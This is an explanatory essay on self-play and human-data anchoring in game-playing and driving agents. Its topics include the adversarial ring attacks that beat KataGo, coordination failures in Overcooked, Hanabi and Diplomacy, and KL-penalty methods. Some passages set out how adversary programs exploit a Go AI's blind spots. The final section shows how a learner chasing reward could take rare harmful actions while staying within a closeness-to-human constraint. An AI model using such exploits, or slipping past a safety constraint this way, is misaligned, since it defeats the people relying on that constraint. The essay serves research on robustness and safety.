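After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily for captures, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it played with a grasp of influence, territory, and life and death (whether a group of stones can be made safe from capture). It also found corner sequences that professionals had worked out over generations, though it later dropped some of them. At 47 hours the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also play, but it later preferred a variation they had not known.

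The program learned ladders surprisingly late in its training. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the other has only one way to extend it, and the same threat repeats one step further along the diagonal. The chase can last dozens of moves, and its outcome depends on whether it runs into one of the fleeing player's stones on the far side of the board. Beginners learn this early because somebody shows them the pattern and they can follow the diagonal by eye. A program that looks ahead move by move has to search very deep to reach the outcome.

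Later programs had the same difficulty. Wang, Gleave and colleagues report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that Go programs misjudge ladders even with thousands of simulations per move. The developers of KataGo, a leading open-source program that learns by self-play, solved the problem by writing a separate ladder routine and feeding its results to the network. They also added to its training a large collection of variations of one especially complicated opening. In both cases, people supplied knowledge that the program had not reliably learned from self-play.

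In chess, researchers have looked for human concepts inside the network by *probing*, which tests whether a simple formula can recover some quantity, such as the safety of the king, from the network's internal activity. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could recover many human concepts accurately, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Many of these concepts became recoverable around the time the program's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to choose moves or divides up the game as a human player would.

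*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that people lack. The researchers first found patterns in AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games. They then extracted candidate concepts from the network and kept those that another program could learn from examples and that were new compared with human play. To test whether people could understand and apply the concepts, they had four of the world's top grandmasters study positions that illustrated them. The method only finds concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's internal activity, and four players are a small sample. Still, the work suggests that some of what self-play adds is knowledge people can learn, and not just faster calculation.

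### Why Go suited this method

AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules built in, so it could play as many games as its computers could run, and losing did no harm. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so its makers also turned each position into eight training examples.

Every game also had a definite winner because DeepMind trained the program with Tromp–Taylor scoring, a mechanical rule that can score any position. Human players stop when they agree on who owns which territory, and human scoring rules are not well defined if the game ends before that. Silver and Hassabis hoped to apply similar techniques to other "structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

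The last condition concerns the opponent. Go is a *two-player zero-sum game*, which means that whatever one player gains the other loses. Let u(x, y) be the first player's expected result when the players use strategies x and y. The minimax theorem says that

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = V.

V is the value of the game. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy, one that achieves the maximum on the left, gets at least V on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, V is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. Against somebody who always plays rock, this strategy wins, loses and draws equally often. In Go with equal turns as Black and White, an equilibrium player would win at least half its games.

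A program that found such a strategy would not need to know how people play, because an unfamiliar human move could not reduce its result below the guaranteed level. The guarantee does not apply to games with partners, where a good result depends on what the partner expects.

The guarantee also sets only a minimum. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each option a third of the time only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while paper would win every time. The guarantee applies only to an equilibrium strategy, which self-play may not find. A learner that always trains to beat its latest copy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back. Some idealised forms of self-play avoid this and provably approach an equilibrium, for example by responding to the average of all past play. Researchers had hoped that such cycles would matter less among strong Go players, because players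 of real games can usually be ranked consistently by skill.

### Beating KataGo with bad Go

Wang and colleagues tested this hope on KataGo. They trained an *adversary*, a program built only to beat one particular opponent. It started from random play and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could query that network on any position but had no access to the network's internal numbers.

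The first adversary exploited the scoring rule. It took one corner and scattered hopeless stones through the rest of the board. People would agree to remove those stones, but Tromp–Taylor scoring leaves them in place, which keeps KataGo from scoring the territory around them. KataGo, playing without search, passed as though it had already won. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and the adversary won. This strategy won 99.9 per cent of games, and training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The strategy stopped working once KataGo had a modest amount of search or a rule against passing early.

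The researchers then added such a rule and trained a second adversary, which found a more serious weakness. A group of stones is captured when the opponent fills its last *liberty*, an empty point next to the group. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple defensive move, but doesn't make it. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network passes information round the ring and counts the same liberties several times.

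This adversary won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which is already well above human strength. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo used ten million, which would take more than an hour per move on good home equipment. Yet ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. It played over 2,300 games in a month on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

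People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players reproduced the attack against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt.

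### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of games, 0.08 per cent at first, started from hand-picked positions with rings. The original adversary then won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer. A new ring attack won 56 per cent of games against a network from May 2024, even at 65,536 simulations per move. Against a network from December 2023, another adversary used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

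The researchers also trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. A separately trained adversary, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent at 512 simulations. This adversary won only 4 per cent at 4,096, so the defence had made attacks harder. But each defence worked mainly against the rings KataGo had already been trained against, even though the new rings were no harder for a person to handle.

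Wang had asked whether the fault lay in convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, or in the way AlphaZero and its successors train. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search it played at the level of top professionals, but it still lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack. That makes convolution an unlikely cause, though a much deeper transformer might behave differently. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only against an opponent with the same habits does little to encourage exploration, and if neither copy can attack a ring, neither learns to defend one. They acknowledge that the cause could also be deep learning more generally.

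*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the attacks on KataGo and ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders among the imperfections of programs trained in this way. But it relies on the earlier experiments, which tested no network newer than the one from May 2024, so they do not show whether the KataGo of 2026 is equally vulnerable.

A match in July 2026 tested a different kind of weakness. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He chose the handicap himself because people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (quoted in Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). The press accounts describe fights and territory, and mention no ring attack. KataGo won the first game after an odd second move. Shin thought the move slightly bad in itself,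 but it made his month of preparation useless. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports his view that KataGo is "too perfect" and takes no desperate risks when it is behind. One might expect this of a program that learned to assume a strong opponent. But three games are few, and Shin would not claim that he could win consistently with two stones.

Shin's preparation also drew on discoveries from AI play. In the second game he followed a corner sequence from the AI era for more than 50 moves without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The professional Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times that a human player would have found even a three-stone handicap difficult without ten years of learning from AI.

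### Whether human games would have helped

A program trained on human games would not necessarily learn to recognize the danger to a ring, even though amateurs see it easily. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, so the games would include few examples, and fewer still in which one player tried to capture the ring and the other had to defend it. A general understanding of liberties protects people, who apply it to shapes they have never seen. A record of their moves contains that understanding only indirectly.

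KataGo's history also suggests that adding human games would not be an easy fix. Wu spent hours choosing positions that contrasted safe and endangered rings, which provided far more concentrated human knowledge than ordinary game records, and new attacks still succeeded. Human games might still help by exposing the program to opponents with different habits. Training against a varied population of programs, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft, could serve the same purpose. Tseng and colleagues suggest such methods but did not test them in Go.

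The closest thing to direct evidence comes from another team's network, part transformer and part convolutional, which learned from recorded games instead of self-play. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to some ring positions. They describe the training data for this network and a similar project together, as games played by programs and by people, so the result does not isolate the effect of human examples.

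The attacks show that self-play can leave serious gaps in a superhuman program, but they don't show that human examples would have filled them. Nobody in these studies attacked AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, and people who play Go differ from the programs in much more than their training data. A proper test would train two otherwise identical programs, one starting from random play and the other from human games, continue both with self-play, and then train a new adversary against each.

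## Why self-taught agents fit badly with people, and how human data corrects it

When driving on the left and driving on the right earn the same reward, chance decides which one a self-taught program adopts. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each receives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide. Both cars are driven by copies of the program, which choose sides at random at first. If the copies happen to keep left slightly more often in the early meetings, keeping left earns slightly more, so training makes it more common until every copy does it. If local people drive on the other side, the program will collide with the first human driver it meets, despite its perfect record in training.

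More training does not help, because the game contains no information about which conventions people use. The problem grows quickly with the number of conventions. If a task involves ten independent conventions with two equally good options each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to coordinate perfectly, and a learner that settles each one by chance matches people on all ten about once in a thousand tries. Language is an extreme case. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an agent that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up using English.

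The minimax guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't protect a program that has to cooperate with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two very small games. In the competitive one, the program assumes that its opponent will reply well and picks a move that should earn it 3 points, but it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, it picks a move that earns 8 points if its partner follows up correctly, but only 1 point, the worst result in the game, if the partner gets this wrong. A self-taught program can therefore do badly with human partners even where there is only one sensible convention, because people make mistakes that its copies never made.

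### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and serve it. The team receives 20 points for each soup. The study used five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily collide and another where neither cook can finish a soup alone.

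For each kitchen, the researchers recorded between 12 and 17 usable games played by two people and split the records into two halves. They used behavioural cloning to train a model of a human cook on each half. One clone served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a person in the tests. The researchers then compared four kinds of agent: one that learned by self-play, one that learned in a population of three learners, the first clone itself, and one that learned by reinforcement learning with that clone as its partner.

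The self-play and population agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the human stand-in they struggled even to match the clone's score. The agent that had practised with the clone did much better. Some loss was unavoidable, because no partner can make up for all the stand-in's errors. To estimate that loss, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the stand-in itself. This agent scored far higher with the stand-in than the self-play agents did, but lower than they did with copies of themselves, so the stand-in's errors explain only part of the drop.

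Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the clone again scored higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01), though by less than in the simulations. These results exclude 41 games that the researchers discarded as broken or uncooperative, including some in which people kept getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

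The self-play agents' habits visibly clashed with people's. In a kitchen with two pots, these agents used only the top one. When a human partner filled the bottom pot, the agent stood and waited for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to go round in one direction for a given part of the job, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the clone stuck to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to its partner's route.

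During a game, people learned where not to stand, so they gave way to the self-play agents. This probably explains why the agents did less badly with real people than with the stand-in, which could not adapt.

Another possible explanation is that the clone helped because it acts partly at random, which leads its partner into many unusual situations. If so, any erratic partner might have worked as well as a human-like one. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because the population agent also had varied partners and did no better than the self-play agent. But three learners provide little variety, and other researchers have since tried to get the same benefit from larger and more diverse populations.

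### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game that depends heavily on convention. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so only the partner can see them. The players try to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player may play a card, discard one, or use a token to give a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The maximum score is 25. The players start with only eight hint tokens, so experienced players agree that a hint means more than its literal content.

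Self-taught agents develop such codes too, but theirs can be arbitrary. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to name red or yellow to signal that the partner's newest card was safe to play, a convention no person would immediately understand.

Such agents fail with each other as well as with people. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, paired agents from separate training runs, and the mixed teams scored only slightly above zero. The agents were competent players and had often learned by the same method, but they had developed different codes only because of chance in training.

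*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, by Siu, Peña and colleagues, collects scores from earlier work. An agent called SAD averaged 24.0 points with copies of itself and 3.0 with agents from other training runs. A version with an additional training task averaged 24.0 with copies of itself, 21.1 with other agents and 9.2 with people. The original experiments used different conditions, which could explain small differences between these scores but are unlikely to explain a fall from 24.0 to 9.2.

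### Attempts to do without human data

The *Other-Play* method removes arbitrary codes by using the game's symmetries. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so the program can rename them for one of the two players during training. A hint about red cards may then reach the partner as a hint about blue ones. This breaks codes that depend on a colour's name, but the partner can still draw inferences from which cards the hint pointed out. Siu and colleagues collected scores in which Other-Play averaged 24.1 with copies of itself, 22.5 with agents from other training runs and 15.8 with people.

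Other-Play has two limits. The designer has to list the symmetries, which is harder for a street than for a pack of cards. The method also helps only when agents can coordinate without an arbitrary convention. Left and right are mirror images, so it would discourage an agent from relying on either, but drivers need to agree on a side of the road, and people have already chosen one.

Siu and colleagues expected Other-Play to be a better partner for people than SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. People clearly preferred SmartBot on almost every question, including trust and how well they understood their partner. According to *In Pursuit of Predictive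 Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), SmartBot's rules use common human conventions, so people seem to have liked a partner whose habits they recognised.

Another approach is to have the agent practise with many different partners. Strouse and colleagues proposed *Fictitious Co-Play*, which first trains a population of self-play agents from different random starts and saves copies at several stages. It then trains a new agent to do well with all of them, including the early copies, which play badly. This exposes the new agent to different conventions and levels of skill without any human data.

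But every partner in the population has learned to pursue the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked in which players can make soup from onions or tomatoes. A person might dislike onions and collect only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and added onions to the tomato soup, which spoiled it for both players because no order called for the mixture.

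*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had more success with CoMeDi, an agent that trains on a set of deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, 25 people tried four agents, and only CoMeDi beat the average score of people playing with an expert human partner, by a just-significant margin (p = 0.045). The paper attributes this to CoMeDi having found several conventions that people use and handling departures from them better. The result gives some support to the idea that enough variety can replace human examples, at least in a small kitchen with few ways to go round.

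*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers compare methods with and without human data on Hanabi. The team built artificial human partners from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games taken from a website for Hanabi players, first by cloning and then by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from the clone. The two-player clones scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of their games. Self-play reduced this to 0.1 per cent or less, and the partners still predicted 63 per cent of human moves, 3 and 8 percentage points fewer than the clones.

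Competitors do not get the full data. They receive 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, and play 1,000 test games with the artificial partners through a server. Dizdarević and colleagues tested several methods themselves:

| Method | Human games used | Score, two players | Score, three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | none | 21.04 | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning with a cloned partner | small set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
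| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play with a human anchor | small set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play | none | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Behavioural cloning | small set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Reinforcement learning with a cloned partner | full set | 22.59 | 18.80 |

These teams usually do fairly well, but sometimes a misunderstood hint ruins the game, which an average score doesn't show. Other-Play's median score with two players is 19, well above its mean of 13.91, because the game ends with no points after three mistakes.

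*Off-Belief Learning*, the most successful method without human data, starts with an agent that takes its partner's actions at face value. A hint that a card is red means only that the card is red. Each further level of training adds inferences based on the level below, and the version in the table is the fourth level. It scored higher than the methods that learned from 1,858 human games. But an agent that Dizdarević and colleagues trained with a clone based on all the human data beat Off-Belief Learning by 1.55 points. That comparison favours human data somewhat, because the test partners came from the same records.

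Off-Belief Learning works in Hanabi partly because hints have a literal meaning that everyone shares, so an agent can start from that meaning and come close to how people play. Driving on the right has no such meaning, so even an agent that took other drivers' behaviour at face value would have to see some traffic to learn which side people drive on there.

People can also explain their conventions to an agent in writing. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 points in two-player games when the researchers described only the state of the game, and 9.91 when they also described the conventions that players on the website use. With three players, the explanation made almost no difference (14.38 and 14.62). Each figure is an average over only 100 games.

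The challenge's artificial partners resemble the website's players, who all follow one family of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet compared the partners with real people in live play.

### How an anchor works

An anchored learner trades reward against closeness to the human-like anchor policy τ. Let u(a) be the expected reward of action a, given what the other players do. The learner looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

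Σ π(a) u(a) − λ KL(π‖τ).

The number λ sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from human play. At λ = 0 human play has no effect on the learner, and as λ grows the learner comes closer to copying it.

As long as u is fixed, there is an exact solution. Define

π\*(a) = τ(a) exp(u(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ τ(a) exp(u(a)/λ).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives u(a) = λ ln(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ ln Z. If one puts this into the quantity above, τ cancels, and what remains is

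λ ln Z − λ KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique best policy.

The learner starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose people choose among three actions with probabilities τ = (0.70, 0.29, 0.01), and the rewards are u = (0, 0.5, 1), so that people rarely take the best action. At λ = 1 the multipliers are 1, 1.65 and 2.72. The products are 0.70, 0.478 and 0.027, and dividing by their sum gives about (0.58, 0.40, 0.02). The learner has shifted slightly from the most common action towards the second. At λ = 0.1 the multipliers are 1, 148 and about 22,000, and the result is about (0.003, 0.16, 0.83), so the learner usually takes the action that people rarely take. If people never took that action, its probability would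 stay at zero for any positive λ.

When two actions earn exactly the same reward, their multipliers are equal, so the learner keeps the human ratio between their probabilities however small λ is. An anchor can therefore determine how the learner chooses between actions with equal rewards. But in a game with other learners, u is not fixed, because it depends on the conventions they have adopted.

In the narrow-road example, suppose that 99 per cent of people keep right. If the other cars also keep right 99 per cent of the time, the reward and the anchor both favour the right. But if the other cars all keep left, keeping left earns 1 and keeping right earns 0. At λ = 1, the learner's odds of keeping left are (0.01/0.99) × e ≈ 0.03, so it goes back to keeping right, as people do. At λ = 0.1 they are (0.01/0.99) × e¹⁰ ≈ 222, so it joins the others on the left. A group of learners that has already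 settled on the wrong side can therefore stay there if the anchor is weak. Applying the anchor while the convention is forming makes this less likely, because the first copies start close to the human custom and then predict that the others will follow it too.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including a rival's. Players can hardly win without support from rivals, although only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

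If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of the number of centres that player holds, divided by the sum of these squares for all seven players. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

Jacob and colleagues introduced *piKL*, an anchored method for this game. On each turn, a network that imitates human players proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. The program then simulates the turn many times. In each simulation, every player picks an action from its current policy, and the program calculates what each of that player's other actions would have earned if everyone else had made the same choices. It keeps a running average Q(a) of these rewards and sets the player's next policy close to τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), scaled to add up to 1. This is the solution above, with the average reward in place of a fixed u. Repeating this lets each player's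 policy adjust to the others.

With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. At 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent more than a search with no anchor and predicted human orders about 6 per cent better. So a weak anchor improved its results, probably because it made the search's predictions of the other players more realistic. Jacob and colleagues also prove that the distance from human play, KL(π‖τ), cannot exceed D/λ in the long run, where D is an upper bound on the rewards.

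Bakhtin and colleagues added the anchor to self-play training and replaced the single λ with several, because people differ and a player who usually follows habit may calculate carefully on one turn. Each time the program simulates a turn, it draws a λ at random for each player. During play, it draws from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The higher a player's λ, the more closely the player follows human habits instead of pursuing a better score.

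After this calculation, the program chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 so that its openings vary and look more human. At 0.0001, an advantage of 0.1 percentage points of the final score multiplies an action's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the anchor has almost no effect on the program's own choices. The program fits in with people mainly because it predicts that they will behave like humans and has learned the value of positions in games where the other players do so. Carroll and colleagues' cook likewise trained with an imitation of a person but was free to behave differently.

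Of the resulting programs, *Diplodocus-Low* was trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and *Diplodocus-High* with 0.01 and 0.1. Bakhtin and colleagues entered both in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew a program was playing but not which player it was.

Two other programs took part for comparison. *BRBot* had learned to play against a program that only imitated people. *DORA* had learned by self-play, starting from random networks, and reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. Each of the four programs played 50 games.

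Diplodocus-High averaged 27 per cent (standard error 4 points), Diplodocus-Low 26 (± 4), BRBot 23 (± 4) and DORA 13 (± 3). A statistical rating of the 43 participants with at least five games ranked these programs first, third, sixth and thirty-second, respectively. The best-ranked human averaged 25 per cent over 13 games.

The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error and is little evidence of a real difference by itself. Bakhtin and colleagues also caution that the results do not show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The contractor who ran the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which. Each named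 one of the two Diplodocus programs as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

DORA had never seen a human game. To test whether starting from human games would be enough, Bakhtin and colleagues used *DNVI*, a similar program whose networks learned from human games before continuing with self-play. It had no anchor, and as training went on, its play moved away from human play and it became worse at predicting human moves. In games among a mixed group of programs, it scored 15 per cent, compared with 13 for DORA and 28 to 29 for the two versions of Diplodocus, all with the same network design.

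Starting from human play determines only the first policy. After that, each update follows the reward, and nothing reverses a change away from human habits if it doesn't lower the reward when copies play each other. The copies then adapt to the change, which makes it the best play among them. A variant of DNVI that kept its training games closer to human play by leaving the updated policy out of them scored 20 per cent. Dizdarević and colleagues likewise found in Hanabi that self-play from a human clone without a penalty produced policies that were weak, incompatible with people, or both.

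Researchers who want an agent to keep human conventions through long training therefore need to keep human data in the training objective. AlphaGo Master also started from human games and then trained by self-play, but any drift from human habits did no harm in Go because the program had no partner to coordinate with.

### Driving

Self-play leaves both kinds of problem unsolved for a driving agent. The agent has to share conventions with other drivers, and a simple reward leaves out much of what people consider normal driving. Some developers write more of this into the reward by hand. GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system, needed nine separately tuned reward terms, according to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026). In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, they kept the reward simple and added a small amount of human data instead.

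The simulator uses nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. Each car, cyclist or pedestrian starts where the real one did and has to reach the point where the real one ended up. It receives a reward of +1 for arriving, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing otherwise. In self-play, copies of one policy control every road user in the scene. Training covers 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on a single graphics card.

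The anchor is a model trained to imitate the human drivers of Waymo's cars. With 30 minutes of data, it drives poorly, completing only 37 per cent of test scenes without colliding or leaving the road. The self-play policy still learns something useful from it, because the anchor only needs to pull the policy towards human choices, while the reward teaches the policy to avoid crashes.

This method penalises KL(τ‖π), the opposite direction from piKL. For fixed rewards, the best policy then has a different form:

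π(a) = λ τ(a) / (μ − u(a)),

where μ is the number, larger than every u(a), that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the three actions from before and λ = 0.1, this gives about (0.07, 0.06, 0.87) instead of (0.003, 0.16, 0.83). The rewarding action dominates in both cases, but the most common human action keeps a probability of 7 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent, because dropping a common human action costs more in this direction. Jacob and colleagues, who used both directions in different games, did not find the choice critical for their purposes.

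The researchers tested each policy by having it drive a single car through 10,000 new scenes in which everyone else repeated their recorded movements. They counted all collisions and, separately, those the controlled car caused. The figures below are percentages of scenes. The last column gives the share in which the car arrived without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off the road | Successful |
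|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

At-fault collisions fell by two thirds when the policy was anchored to half an hour of human driving. SMART, a system that mainly imitates, caused collisions in 12.5 per cent of scenes after learning from the same amount of data, and in 1.6 per cent after learning from 52 days of driving. The anchored policy's at-fault collisions were also less violent. The impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour in 2.0 per cent of them, compared with 23.3 per cent without the anchor.

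Much of the improvement seems to come from slower driving. The policy without human data reached its destination in 3.8 seconds on average, and the anchored policy took 6.4. Measured along the road, the policy without human data was on average 13.3 metres from where the human driver had been at the same moment, and the anchored policy was 5.6 metres away. In the videos, the anchored car leaves more room, gives way at junctions and waits where the other squeezes through a gap.

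Unlike the arbitrary choice of side, hurrying comes from the training objective, which discounts rewards by 1 per cent for each step. Arriving after 38 steps is therefore worth 0.68, and arriving after 64 is worth only 0.53. The human data worked against this unintended incentive to hurry.

The table also shows that cars left the road more than twice as often with 30 minutes of human data as with none. This cancelled out the reduction in collisions, so the share of successful scenes hardly changed. With ten minutes of data, the anchored policy was worse overall than plain self-play, and its total collisions rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent. A poor clone may pull the car towards poor steering, but Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not yet understand how the quality of the anchor affects the result.

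The "thirty minutes" figure also covers only the demonstrations. The road maps, starting positions and destinations come from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, and every policy uses them, including the one without an anchor. A car that starts in the correct lane and has to reach a point where a person drove probably gets a strong clue about which side of the road to use. The experiment therefore measures what demonstrations add to a simulator that already contains a good deal of human behaviour, and does not cleanly test whether self-play alone would find the correct side.

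The recorded drivers cannot react, so they are an imperfect substitute for people. They may run into the back of a car that has slowed down, so the researchers count at-fault collisions separately. They also never brake for a car that pushes in, so the test cannot show whether real drivers would have made room for the more aggressive policy, as people did for the headstrong cooks in Overcooked. Policies that practised directly with recorded traffic did even better on this test, causing collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes. When they drove among their own copies, however, their collision rate rose to 0.8 to 1.2 per cent, higher than that of the anchored policies. A low collision rate among recorded drivers can come from learning to avoid traffic that never responds.

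In the 200 hardest scenes, which require close coordination, the anchored policies caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time, but still did better than the other methods. In some of these scenes, a recorded driver cuts in so abruptly that almost no response could have prevented a collision. Cornelisse and colleagues have not tested the policies on real roads.

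## Where closeness to human behaviour fails as a constraint

Anchoring a learner to human behaviour can also serve as a safety measure. KL(π‖human) is infinite for any policy that sometimes does what people never do, so a learner that has to keep it finite never takes such an action, however much reward it would bring. Nobody has to list the forbidden actions or explain why people avoid them.

The protection is much weaker for actions that people take rarely. Suppose people cause some harm in one run of a task in a million, and the learner has a budget of 10 nats for the whole run. If it causes the harm with probability P and otherwise behaves like people, the divergence is

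P ln(P / 10⁻⁶) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P) / (1 − 10⁻⁶)).

At P = 0.76 this is about 10 nats, so the learner could cause the harm in three runs out of four without exceeding its budget. The anchor that Cornelisse and colleagues used for driving penalised the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(τ‖π), so it never ruled out any action completely.

### The anchor is only a model of people

Measuring a learner's distance from people would require the probability of every human action in every situation. Nobody has these numbers, so designers use a model trained on demonstrations as an anchor. Let h stand for what people really do, τ for the anchor model and π for the learner. Behavioural cloning makes KL(h‖τ) small, and the budget keeps KL(π‖τ) small. The designer also wants KL(π‖h) to be small, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping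 the first two small does not guarantee this.

The counterexample needs only two actions, pressing a button or not pressing it. Suppose people (h) never press it, and the model (τ) gives pressing it a probability of 0.001. The model is an excellent copy of people, with KL(h‖τ) = ln(1/0.999) ≈ 0.001 nats. A learner (π) that behaves exactly like the model has KL(π‖τ) = 0, but KL(π‖h) is infinite because the learner sometimes presses the button. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't guarantee that two things close to a third are close to each other.

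One press in a thousand may be tolerable, but if pressing earns a reward, that encourages the learner to press more often. Pressing every time diverges from human behaviour by ln(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, which is within a limit of 10 nats.

### Simple behaviour in new situations

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that the problem remains even with an ideal imitator, which one might expect to give such actions almost no probability.

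The imitator uses every computer program that could predict what the demonstrator does. Before it sees any data, it assigns each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After each human action, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to that action. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This method is called *Solomonoff induction*, and it formalizes the preference for simple explanations that fit the data.

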